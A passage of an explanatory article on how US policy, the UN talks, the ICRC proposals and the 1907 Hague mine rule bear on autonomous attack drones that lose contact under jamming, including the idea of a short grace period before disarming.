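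### The 2026 memorandum and the new targeting doctrine

In June 2026 the White House gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered it to review the text every year after that. The Office of the Federal Register's *National Security Presidential Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026) dates the order to 5 June, so the deadline was 3 September. Just Security described the update as pending in July. The 2023 text still seems to be the latest public version.

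The memorandum doesn't mention lost communications, but it requires AI for national security to be robust and controllable, and these two aims conflict for a jammed drone. The White House defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including conditions the system wasn't intended for, which favours a drone that can finish its attack under jamming. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed, but nobody can do either once the link has failed.

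The definition doesn't require a person to take the corrective action, so an onboard program could resolve part of the conflict by checking the drone's behaviour and stopping the attack if something went wrong. But unless the program had separate sensors, it would have to detect the problem with the same ones that had failed to recognise it. The memorandum also provides for a classified annex, which may cover lost contact.

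The Pentagon's thinking may be changing. In April 2026 it approved a new doctrine for choosing targets, which it did not publish. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the doctrine says a human currently starts each action, and envisages future systems in which AI does so while a human monitors it. It says fast-moving wars and rivals' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems", but also warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight and keeps commanders responsible for following the law of war.

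This change would alter the effect of jamming. A jammer prevents new attacks if a person has to start each one. If the AI starts them and a person only monitors, jamming cuts off the monitor, and the attacks can continue unless the weapon has instructions to stop. An army that made this change would have to decide what its weapons should do without a monitor, and Bloomberg's account of the doctrine doesn't cover that decision.

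The doctrine describes a possible future and does not authorise any particular weapon. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Just Security found no reports that the United States uses fully autonomous offensive weapons, but it also found no direct official statement that it doesn't.

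The Pentagon is preparing to use far more drones. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a new command is supposed to unite the armed forces' scattered drone programmes and reach its first stage of readiness by October 2027. If the 2023 rules still apply by then, its commander will need specific approval before changing drones so that they search for targets when jammed.

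Neither the memorandum nor either version of the directive mentions that a fail-safe default might encourage an enemy to jam. The requirement to test against adaptive adversaries comes closest. In practice, the rules let designers use target lock to reduce the benefit of jamming without allowing drones to choose new targets.

### The United Nations talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Just Security traces the talks to a 2013 decision to bring experts together. In 2023 the UN's New Agenda for Peace set 2026 as the target for a binding agreement to prohibit fully autonomous weapons. The talks had not produced one by July 2026, partly because governments disagreed over what counts as an autonomous weapon.

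A case from Libya shows why the definition matters for weapons that lose contact. A 2021 UN report described the use of the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, against supply convoys and retreating fighters. According to Just Security, the drones attacked without a data connection to their operators, and some analysts concluded that they were fully autonomous. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says a human operator carries out the drone's precision strikes.

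A person may have chosen the targets before the drones lost contact, so an attack without a connection doesn't prove that the drones chose the targets themselves. To find out, investigators would need to know what the operators saw and ordered, or recover the drones' software. If a treaty banned autonomous weapons, violations would be just as hard to establish whenever one side jammed the other's drones, because an outside observer would see only a drone that kept attacking.

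The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, reports that a growing number of states and campaign groups want autonomous weapons regulated or banned. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called autonomous weapons that kill "morally repugnant", according to NDTV. Campaigners want the rules to require meaningful human control, a stronger standard than the American one of appropriate human judgement. Russia has long argued that existing law is sufficient and opposed a new treaty.

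The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the laws of war, recommended in 2021 that states ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. It recommended that states limit the targets, duration, area and scale of use of other autonomous weapons, and require human supervision that allows timely intervention and deactivation.

The ICRC's proposal would have little effect on a drone that finishes an attack on a gun its operator has marked, because a person chose the target. It would matter much more for a drone that searches for targets. If intervention has to remain possible throughout the search, the drone must stop searching when it loses contact, and an enemy could protect an area by jamming signals there. If the requirement also allows a timer or another onboard mechanism to deactivate the drone, the drone could keep searching for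 a limited period. Governments that want a treaty to remain workable under heavy jamming would need to decide which requirement they mean.

States that oppose new limits could argue that a duty to stay in contact would benefit whichever side jammed more. But if both armies had accepted the treaty, the duty would apply to both and neither would gain a general advantage, though the army with better jammers would benefit most. An army that ignored the treaty would benefit more than one that followed it. Armies could also use fibre-optic cable, jam-resistant radio links and scouting to meet the duty without giving up all their attacks.

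### The 1907 rule on drifting mines

Governments have agreed before that a weapon should become harmless after its owner loses control of it. The Eighth Hague Convention of 1907 prohibits unanchored contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them, unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them ceases to control them. This rule was meant to protect neutral and civilian ships from mines that drifted away from a battle. The convention also requires torpedoes to become harmless if they miss.

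The mine rule resembles a fail-safe default, but an enemy can't exploit it as easily. A minelayer's crew loses control of a mine by dropping it and sailing away, so there is no radio link to jam, and an enemy can only wait for the mines to become harmless. They remain dangerous for up to an hour, which may be long enough to delay a fleet chasing the minelayer.

A fail-safe drone disarms as soon as it loses contact, so an enemy with a jammer can choose when that happens. A designer could copy the mine rule by giving the drone a short grace period before it disarms, during which it may finish an attack on a target that a person has already marked. Jamming would then stop the attack only if it began while the drone was still too far away to reach its target within the grace period.

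The grace period could be much shorter than an hour. A typical front-line jammer reaches 300 metres, which the quadcopter covers in 15 seconds at 20 metres a second. With a 15-second grace period, such a jammer beside the gun could no longer turn the drone back, and a pedestrian could walk only about 22 metres towards the gun after the operator lost control. With a one-minute grace period, the drone could fly 1,200 metres and get past some stronger jammers, but the pedestrian could walk about 90 metres.

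An enemy could respond with a directional antenna that reaches several kilometres, or by placing jammers further forward. Both cost more than a small jammer beside the gun. The grace period also depends on the operator marking the gun before the link fails. Current Ukrainian guidance modules allow this from about a kilometre away.
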